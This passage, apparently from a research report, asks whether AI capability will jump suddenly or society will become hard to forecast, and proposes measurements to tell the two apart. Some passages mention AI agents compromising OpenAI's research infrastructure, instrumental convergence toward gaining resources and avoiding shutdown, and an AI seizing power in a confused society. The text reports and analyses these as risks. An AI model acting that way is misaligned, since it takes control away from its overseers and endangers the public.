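Thorstad's paper appeared before these measurements, but its main objection concerns a question they don't settle. He grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. Some advocates of the idea imagine machines a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as a person. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so most of them assume that the growth rate also rises. In one of Bostrom's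 models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Fast growth often stops. Thorstad's example is a well-known 1960 model of world population, which was then growing faster and faster. The model predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The actual figure is a little over eight billion, and the projection Thorstad cites shows the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

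He also thinks good ideas get harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years only because companies put vastly more money and people into the work.

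The chip figures are weaker evidence against a loop than they seem. There was time for 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If the work per doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling took only about 14% more work than the last, because 1.14 to the power of 21 or 22 is roughly 18. In the formula given earlier, h would be 1.14, and progress would speed up as long as each doubling made research more than 14% faster. Chip progress didn't speed up, but people did most of the research, and their number doesn't double when chips improve. AI systems that do research could supply the extra labour.

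Thorstad's strong answer is to ask what exactly is doubling. He mentions the claim that machine intelligence has grown 33 million-fold in fifty years, or 25 doublings, and asks in what sense of "intelligence" this could be true and still matter. If the word means computing power, doublings have been fairly easy to achieve, but each may speed up research very little. If it means usefulness in research, a doubling would clearly matter, but nobody knows how much harder the next one would be. An argument for a jump has to use the same measure for both h and s, and the chip figures give only h.

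*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which looked at the research itself, found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This partly answers Thorstad, because it means that there were still plenty of improvements to find when Anthropic was finding them twice as fast. It can't show how many would be left after ten doublings. OpenAI expects that, as AI takes over more tasks, the ones it can't do will increasingly hold up the rest, and that computing power may become a tighter limit.

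Sotala's paper gives weaker support for sudden jumps. He found no good reason to think that reaching superhuman ability must take long, so he concluded only that a rapid rise could not be ruled out. Thorstad would agree, but he thinks that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and the mere possibility of a rapid rise does not provide it.

The best reply to Thorstad may be that catastrophe doesn't require the intelligence explosion he doubts. A company that could run a million copies of a system only slightly better than the best human experts might overwhelm governments that needed ten years to adjust, even if no machine were a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Such a jump would still be abrupt, but it would need only a few doublings. The evidence from 2026 makes a jump of this size much more plausible than it was when Thorstad wrote, though his doubts about an explosion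 remain reasonable.

### Could anyone see past a jump?

The *event horizon thesis* holds that what follows superintelligence will be unpredictable in a way that the results of other technologies are not. *Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012), an entry in LessWrong's wiki, gives this argument for it. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be one yourself, because you could find the cleverest action in any situation by predicting what it would choose. You are not a superintelligence, so you can't always predict what one would do.

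This rules out predicting every action, but other predictions are still possible. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as he does. But she can safely predict that he will win. steven0461 points out that, similarly, someone who knew a superintelligence's goals could predict that it would probably achieve them, without knowing how.

Bostrom objected in 1998 that total unpredictability would leave people no reason to prepare. His objection shows that nobody can consistently use total unpredictability to argue for caution, or for any other policy, because caution might just as easily make the outcome worse. It does not show that the thesis is false, since an unhelpful belief can still be true.

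His other reply, that the creators' values might make the outcome foreseeable, does give a reason to doubt the thesis. Bostrom developed it into the *track hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, if superintelligences have enough power to reshape the world as they wish, the future has a fairly small number of tracks, one for each set of values that the most influential people might plausibly hold at the time. Once events are on a track, they continue towards a world that contains as much of the chosen value as possible. Bostrom accepted that people might not be able to work out what such a world would physically look like, or imagine living in it.

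The track hypothesis depends on the creators managing to pass on their values. Bostrom's view that they would fail only if they made a serious mistake now looks too optimistic. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI system that can replace their researchers. If the first superintelligence had values that nobody chose, knowing who created it would be of little use for forecasting.

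A few predictions would still be possible even then. Nearly any goal is easier for a system to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve once the system is switched off. A system with unknown goals would therefore probably try to gain resources and keep running, which is unwelcome but predictable behavior. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

The event horizon thesis also concerns a different kind of prediction from the everyday expectations that a society depends on. A superintelligence could make daily life very regular by methods that nobody understood. For example, if it wanted people to be paid every Friday, their pay would be more certain than it has ever been.

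### Four combinations

Whether AI capability jumps suddenly and whether people lose the ability to forecast social change are therefore separate questions, and there is a scenario for each of the four combinations of answers.

| | Society stays forecastable | Society stops being forecastable |
|---|---|---|
| **AI capability jumps** | Bostrom's track hypothesis: the creators' values determine the broad outcome | Vinge's wall: nobody can see past superhuman minds |
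| **AI capability does not jump** | Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it: people slowly lose influence and may see it coming | The hypothetical country: AI improves modestly and does as its owners ask, but people can no longer plan around one another |

These placements depend on who is forecasting what. Bostrom's reply concerns only the broad long-run outcome, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that society will stay forecastable. Hobbhahn's scenario belongs in the top row because most of its danger comes from rapid growth in AI capability.

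The position in the bottom right-hand cell has the fewest defenders. Vinge comes close to it in a brief remark about a society with more technology than it can absorb, but he didn't think this led to catastrophe.

### How one could lead to the other

A sudden jump in AI capability could easily destroy the ability to forecast social change. Suppose that over eight months AI became better than people at nearly all office work. Colleges could no longer rely on past employment figures, finance ministries could no longer predict how much income tax they would collect, and rival governments might disagree widely about who would win a war. If a war then followed, the jump would have led to it, but better forecasting might still have prevented it, so the disaster could fairly be blamed on both the jump and the loss of foresight.

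Expecting a jump can do some of the same damage before any jump happens. In November 2026, Cotra reported that Anthropic had told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Suppose a nineteen-year-old takes such statements seriously and puts the chance that AI will take over bookkeeping by the end of 2027 at 50%. A bookkeeping course costs 20 and will be worth 50 to her if bookkeepers are still in demand, and nothing otherwise. If she enrols now, the course is worth 25 on average, so her average gain is 5. If she waits until she knows, she has an even chance of gaining 30, so her average gain is 15. She therefore waits, for the same reason that Bernanke's investors do.

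If thousands of students wait, colleges cannot forecast their enrolment and employers cannot forecast how many bookkeepers there will be in 2030, even though AI has not yet replaced anyone. The problem may not end when the date passes, because if new forecasts then point to 2029, the next class of students may wait too. Governments that expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI face a more dangerous version of the same problem, because Powell's declining states attack early instead of waiting.

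People may also react by preventing the jump. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in July 2026 after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, their forecast for 2027 could turn out wrong because people believed it. A reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development in this way would be what Jedlička calls a social singularity.

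Sudden jumps in AI capability and the loss of the ability to forecast social change could also each happen without the other. A company might keep its fastest-improving systems in its own laboratories and sell only modest products, so that life outside stayed predictable, at least until someone used the stronger systems. Even if Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration held everywhere for ten years and AI improved steadily, firms could still adopt it in sudden waves and parliaments could keep rewriting the law, leaving people as unable to plan as they are in the hypothetical country.

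Losing foresight might make a takeover harder. The AI researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argued that uncertainty accumulates so quickly that it limits how intelligent anything can usefully be. If so, a system trying to seize power in a chaotic society would have trouble predicting whether its plans would work. Sotala replied that humans are probably nowhere near that limit. He noted that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days ahead. A machine with a similar advantage over superforecasters could still make workable plans when everyone else was too confused to act. It would also need to foresee only what mattered to its plan, while a society needs millions of people to predict one another's actions.

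Timing affects how much attention each route deserves. If Lifland and colleagues are right, far more capable systems will arrive before the loss of predictability has had much time to cause harm, and lost foresight would matter mostly for how governments and companies behave in the final months before that. If Thorstad is right that growth will level off, people may spend decades with AI that keeps changing how they work and govern without ever taking control, and the loss of predictability would have much longer to become dangerous.

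## Measurements that would tell the two routes apart

A government that expected a sudden jump in AI capability would want to inspect laboratories and agree on limits with its rivals. One that expected people to lose the ability to plan around one another would do better to change the law less often, decide who is responsible for software agents, and build up reserves. To choose between these policies, a government needs measurements that should differ between the capability-jump route and the predictability route. Many obvious measurements would look similar on both routes, because fast progress in AI can make society harder to forecast, and people who expect a jump may change their plans before it comes.

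### A precedent from economics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed similar tests, using national statistics, for whether computing is about to make economic growth soar. Much depends on how easily cheap computing can replace other inputs. If its price halves and firms buy less than twice as much, its share of their spending falls, and whatever remains scarce holds back growth. If they buy more than twice as much, its share rises, and the economy depends increasingly on its fastest-improving part.

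Nordhaus's model implied that, before a singularity, productivity would grow faster, owners of capital would receive a rising share of income, and computers and software would make up more of that capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

His data predate current AI systems, so his result may no longer hold, but his method is still good. He derived the tests from a model, and readers could see which results would count against a singularity. An analyst who picks indicators after the event can nearly always find one that fits. If seven independent indicators each had a one in ten chance of a false alarm in any year, at least one would give a false alarm in about half of all years.

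On the predictability route, forecasts of wages, elections and wars might get worse while AI capability stays on its earlier trend. On the capability-jump route, capability might instead rise faster than its earlier trend, and companies' internal systems might become far more capable than the ones they sell. Forecasts of ordinary life would stay good until the new systems, or fear of them, affected the rest of society.

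### Asking the same questions every year

The most direct measurement would be to ask good forecasters the same kinds of questions every year, over the same time horizon, and see whether their scores get worse. The analyst would need the Brier scores as well as forecast skill, because skill is measured against a baseline and can rise even as forecasts get worse, if the baseline gets worse faster.

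A shift toward harder questions can look like a loss of foresight. Suppose forecasters score 0.05 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones, where lower is better. If 80% of the questions are easy, their average is 0.08. If only half are easy the next year, their average worsens to 0.125, even though they forecast each kind of question as well as before.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, supply the most data. *The knowability of the future* covers about a million resolved contracts across four platforms and twelve domains, and finds that events happened about as often as the prices implied. The researchers also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The Israeli science site Hayadan (2026) reports that the markets overestimated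 probabilities in armed conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections.

Forecasts can stay well calibrated while society becomes less predictable. Suppose a market gives half of all events a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, and the events happen at those rates. Its average Brier score is 0.09. If the world became more confusing, the market might give 60% and 40% instead. It could still be perfectly calibrated, but its score would worsen to 0.24. Yearly Brier scores for a fixed set of social questions would reveal the change. Nobody appears to have published such a series covering many years.

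*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) could help someone start tracking calibration over time, because it breaks down the calibration of two large prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, by subject and by the time left before the answer is known. On Kalshi, the calibration of political bets varied with their size. On Polymarket, the same effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for many bets belonging to the same market. The figures could therefore change if bettors moved from one platform to the other, even if society had not changed.

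### The unforecastable part of the economy

Economists have a longer record for their own subject. Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2013), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, estimated how unpredictable the American economy had been in each month since 1960. They distinguish uncertainty from mere variation. A toy shop's sales may double every December, but the owner can see this coming and order her stock in October. For each economic series, they define uncertainty h months ahead as

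U(h) = √E[(y(t+h) − E[y(t+h) | I(t)])² | I(t)].

The symbols mean the following:

- y(t+h) is the value of the series h months from now.
- I(t) is the information people have today.
- E[y(t+h) | I(t)] is the best forecast anyone could make with that information.

U(h) is therefore the typical size of the error in the best possible forecast. If the shop owner's best forecast is 100 and sales are equally likely to be 90 or 110, her uncertainty is 10.

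To approximate the best forecast, Jurado and colleagues summarised 279 monthly series in twelve common factors and used these to help forecast 132 of the series, from employment to house building. They then estimated how the size of the forecast errors changed over time and averaged the results. They used so many series because a forecaster who ignores available information makes avoidable errors, and these would look like uncertainty.

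Their index approached or exceeded their threshold for high uncertainty in only 49 of 618 months, all around the recessions of 1973–74, 1981–82 and 2007–09. Bloom's method, which relied on the stock market, had found 17 separate jumps over a similar period. Shocks to the new index also lasted longer, taking 53 months to fade by half, compared with four months for stock-market volatility. Since the index's large rises all accompanied deep recessions, a large rise without one would be unusual and would support the predictability route.

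No such rise had appeared by the end of 2025. Ludvigson reports in *Uncertainty Data* that uncertainty about the wider economy fell by 4.4% in the second half of that year. Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng's one-year-ahead measure, *JLN 1-Year Ahead Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, was 0.853 in December. Ludvigson, Ma and Ng's series for financial markets, *LMN 3 Month Ahead Financial Uncertainty*, stayed between 0.94 and 0.98 from February to June 2026.

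This is fairly good evidence that the American economy as a whole had not become harder to forecast, but the method could miss the kind of change that matters here. Jurado and colleagues use revised data and estimate the relationships between series over the whole period. If AI changed how wages respond to output in 2027, a model fitted to data up to 2030 would partly reflect the new relationship from the start, before any real forecaster could have known it. As a check, they built a version that uses only earlier data for each forecast, which would suit this question better. Ludvigson also removes the spikes that COVID-19 caused in 2020 and 2021. That makes sense for studying business cycles, but a measure of lost foresight should normally keep the shocks that nobody foresaw.

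Surveys of professional forecasters offer a simpler measure, since anyone can compare their predictions with what happened. Some researchers instead use the disagreement between forecasters, which is available at once but misses errors they all share. If ten economists all forecast growth of 2% and output then shrinks by 3%, the measure is zero even though every forecast was wrong by five percentage points. Jurado and colleagues add that forecasters may have financial reasons to misreport what they expect, and that surveys cover fewer than a fifth of the 132 series. Disagreement matters more between rival states, as in Fearon's model, but governments do not publish their estimates of who would win a war.

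### Why counting words measures worry

The best-known uncertainty indices are based on word counts. The Deep Dive's *World Uncertainty Index Hits All-Time High, Surpassing COVID-19 and 2008 Financial Crisis* reports that the index reached its highest recorded level in the third quarter of 2025. The index is based on how often "uncertain" and related words appear in the Economist Intelligence Unit's reports on 143 economies. Ludvigson's measure for the United States went down in the same half-year. The two cover different places, so they could both be right about predictability, but they also measure different things.

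An analyst may write "uncertain" because she cannot forecast, because a politician has done something alarming, or because everyone else is using the word. Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Global Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, which draws on newspapers in 20 countries, fell from 446 in March 2026 to 278 in June. The world's economic policy probably did not become that much easier to forecast in three months. Their *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* for the United States rose by a third between December 2025 and January 2026.

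In *Diverging signals from economic uncertainty measures*, Azqueta-Gavaldón, Diakonova and colleagues examined news from five European countries to see why a newspaper index and a measure of financial stress often disagree. The newspaper index peaked mostly after political and institutional events, while the financial measure peaked when markets were under strain. Both peaked together during crises that affected the whole system. They regard the disagreement as useful because each measure captures a different kind of uncertainty.

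Reyes's *AI Uncertainty (AIU) Index* counts articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together, and describes the result as perceived uncertainty. The index could rise simply because newspapers write more about AI. Worry is still worth measuring, since it leads people to delay investments and governments to arm. But a rise in worry would not distinguish the two routes, because people might be worried about either.

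### Forecasts of war

Conflict is the social outcome where bad forecasts could lead to the most deaths. The main public system for forecasting it is VIEWS, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. Every month, VIEWS forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead.

Its accuracy is hard to summarise in one number. Most countries have no armed conflict in most months, so a forecaster who always predicted zero deaths would nearly always be right but would miss every new war. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) points out that even where tension is rising, the best single guess is often no violence, because escalation can take a long time. The challenge therefore asked researchers for a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities. According to PRIO, teams from 13 institutions submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 in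 advance. Hegre and colleagues (2025) describe simple benchmark models for comparison, so repeating the exercise every year could show whether skill was falling.

Comparing a single forecast with the outcome can mislead. For 2026, VIEWS predicted 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine. ReliefWeb (2025) reported that 59,600 had already been recorded in 2025 when the forecast came out, that the prediction included the possibility of the war ending, and that the model tended to underestimate deaths. If a war has an even chance of ending at once or killing another 57,000 people, a forecast of the average, 28,500 deaths, will be wrong by 28,500 either way, even though the forecaster had the odds right.

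Violence can increase without becoming harder to forecast. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counted 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and found that conflicts between states had doubled from four to eight. But a war that has lasted for years is fairly easy to forecast. The rise in one-sided violence, meaning deliberate attacks on civilians, is more worrying. *UCDP* (Gunnarsson, 2026), an announcement of new data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports that deaths from such attacks rose by more than 400% in a year to about 76,500. The VIEWS figures quoted here cover battle deaths in conflicts that involve a state, so even a perfect score on them would not show that anyone had foreseen these attacks.

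### Behaviour and secret systems

Some of the best evidence would come from how people behave. If landlords, banks and suppliers cannot forecast as far ahead, they should offer shorter contracts, and firms should delay investments they cannot reverse. Statistics offices publish plenty of investment figures, but interest rates, taxes and tariffs also affect investment. Nobody appears to publish a regular measure of how long new contracts last across a whole economy, though a statistics office could build one fairly cheaply from leases, loans and job advertisements.

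The most useful public measures of capability jumps are indices that combine results from many tests. Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's have both steepened, but a single invention can cause one such increase. If AI improvements kept speeding up further improvements, the slope should rise repeatedly. Analysts also need to replace old tests regularly, because an index can flatten when AI has solved nearly everything in it.

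The gap between internal and released systems would be better evidence of a jump than the public index is. Researchers could measure it as the number of months between a company first having a system at a given level and customers being able to use one as good. A rapidly widening gap would suggest that progress was speeding up out of public view. But the gap may also widen because companies are holding back systems that are unsafe, too expensive to run, or more profitable to keep. METR's visit to Anthropic shows that outsiders can study internal progress, but one visit can't show how the gap changes over time. Governments could require the largest developers to report the figure to a regulator every quarter.

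| Indicator | On the predictability route | On the capability-jump route | Data and latest reading | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on fixed social questions | Worsen at the same distance ahead | Hold until the jump affects society | No usable series; *The knowability of the future* gives good calibration for all periods together | Changing mix of questions |
| Errors and disagreement in economic surveys | Rise, most of all where people use AI heavily | Change little at first | Regular surveys of professionals; no usable series for jobs most exposed to AI | Recessions; shared mistakes |
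| Unforecastable part of the economy | Rises without a recession | Changes little at first | Jurado and colleagues: 0.853 in December 2025; Ludvigson: down 4.4% in half a year | Recessions; hindsight in the method |
| Accuracy of conflict forecasts | Falls in many regions | Falls late, if states fear a rival's AI | PRIO forecasts 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026; no usable long series of scores | A few large wars dominate |
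| Length of contracts | Shortens | Shortens if people expect a jump | No usable series | Interest rates and changes in law |
| Postponed investment | Rises | Rises if people expect a jump | Investment figures exist; no usable series isolates postponement | Interest rates, taxes and tariffs |
| Slope of capability indices | Keeps to its trend | Rises repeatedly | Epoch AI: from 6 to 14 points a year; METR: 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic | A single invention; tests that have become too easy |
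| Gap between internal and released systems | Changes little | Widens quickly | No usable series | Delays for safety or profit |

### How forecasters have done on AI

Forecasters have already failed badly on questions about AI. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI's results in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. For each of the four, the table gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters had assigned to what happened.

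| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. This is a serious miss, but the four results are not independent, since all four scores rose as language models improved faster than people expected.

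The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply underestimate all technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across the 38 questions, the typical participant's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The combined forecast of all participants was much more accurate, but not clearly better than assuming the trend would continue.

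Newer forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected increase was public less than three weeks after the survey opened.

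The panel's views of AI's effects on society changed much less. The panel rates AI on a ten-point scale of historical importance, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months, experts' average forecast of AI's rating in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Neither revision was large enough to suggest that the group had abandoned its overall picture of the future.

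### Have the misses spread to jobs?

Forecasters' mistakes matter to a nineteen-year-old choosing a trade if they extend beyond a mathematics test to wages and jobs. The best place to look for such mistakes is young people's employment, where the effects of AI might appear early because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

The findings from 2026 are mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but total employment had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. According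 to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI.

These studies measure what happened to jobs, and none shows that forecasts of jobs got worse. If economists had predicted the 19% gap, their forecast would have been a success even though young workers fared badly. To test whether forecasts got worse, researchers would need predictions for each occupation made before the event, and few of these seem to exist. There is therefore not yet enough evidence to convince a careful sceptic that the errors in forecasting AI have spread to forecasts of social outcomes. They may have spread unnoticed, because few people have looked in a way that could detect it.

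The French result fits both routes. A permanent contract is hard to reverse, so an employer who cannot tell what work she will need in two years may avoid offering one, as Bernanke's investors avoid building a plant. Or she may avoid it because she is confident that AI will soon do the work. Asking employers what they expect and how sure they are would help separate the two explanations.

### Results that would separate the routes

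One clue is whether AI capability jumps before or after social forecasts start to fail. If forecasts of wages and elections fail while AI capability stays on trend, a capability jump cannot be the cause. By late 2026, capability growth had sped up, while the unforecastable part of the American economy had shrunk in the latest data. This somewhat favours the capability-jump route, but forecast failures take longer to show. A company can test a new AI system within days, but a two-year forecast made in January 2027 can't be scored until January 2029. An analyst who dated each failure by when the score arrived could therefore get the order wrong.

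The two routes also differ in how far forecasting errors spread. On the capability-jump route, people might misjudge AI for years and still predict elections, pay and border disputes as well as ever until shortly before the jump. On the predictability route, errors should spread to subjects that have little to do with technology. Repeated panels will provide some of the data needed to test this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers cybercrime and the decline of democracy in large economies, and the 2022 tournament includes a question on how many people in rich countries will be working or looking for work in 2030.

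If AI is the cause, forecasts should get worse fastest where people use it most. Suppose the typical error in one-year pay forecasts grows from 3 to 6 percentage points in occupations that use AI heavily, and from 3 to 4 in the rest. Something else, such as a recession, may have added a point everywhere, so AI's share is closer to 2 points than 3. This comparison could still exaggerate AI's effect if software firms are more sensitive to interest rates than hospitals are, or understate it if bookkeepers who retrain as welders make welders' pay harder to predict too. A jump that stayed inside a few laboratories should leave no such pattern, because firms would not yet be using the new systems.

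Tracking the forecasting scores of people and AI systems over several years would show which kind of foresight had been lost. If people's scores fell while AI scores held steady, society would still have learnable patterns, and the problem would be who had access to the AI forecasts and whether others could trust them. If both got worse on the same questions, society itself would have become harder to predict, at least for the forecasters then available. The near-tie between people and AI systems on Metaculus cannot settle this because it does not show how each group's scores changed over time.

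Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has begun to collect the right kind of data by comparing probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting systems. Only six events have expert forecasts so far, and the groups made their predictions on different dates, so those who answered later may have had more information. A longer study would also need some forecasters who agreed not to consult AI. Otherwise, the human scores might hold up only because people were copying the AI forecasts.

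### How far a reading should change one's mind

Analysts can combine such results using Bayes' rule. They start with the odds between two hypotheses and multiply them by how many times as likely the new result is under the first hypothesis as under the second. Suppose an analyst thinks the predictability route and the capability-jump route are equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. She then learns that errors in wage forecasts have risen sharply in occupations that use AI heavily. If she thinks this is three times as likely under the predictability route, her odds become 3 to 1 in favor of that route, or 75% against 25%.

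A second reading that is also three times as likely on that route as on the other would move her odds to 9 to 1, but only if it adds separate evidence. Suppose the second reading is a rise in errors in forecasts of income-tax receipts. Governments collect much of that tax from wages, so forecasters who misjudge wages will probably misjudge tax receipts too. Once she knows about the wages, the second reading might be only 1.2 times as likely on the predictability route as on the other. Her odds should then be 3.6 to 1, or stay at 3 to 1 if the tax figures follow entirely from the wage figures. Anyone combining the four AI test results in the 2022 tournament also needs to account for this kind of overlap.

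Even odds between the two routes also leave out the possibility that the world is on neither. Suppose she gives each route a 10% chance and neither an 80% chance, ignoring the case where both happen. The wage reading has a 60% chance of appearing on the predictability route and a 20% chance otherwise. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the reading gives 0.06 for the predictability route, 0.02 for the capability-jump route and 0.16 for neither, which add up to 0.24. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 25%, about 8% and about 67%. She should now think the predictability route is three times as likely as the capability-jump route, but that the world is probably on neither.
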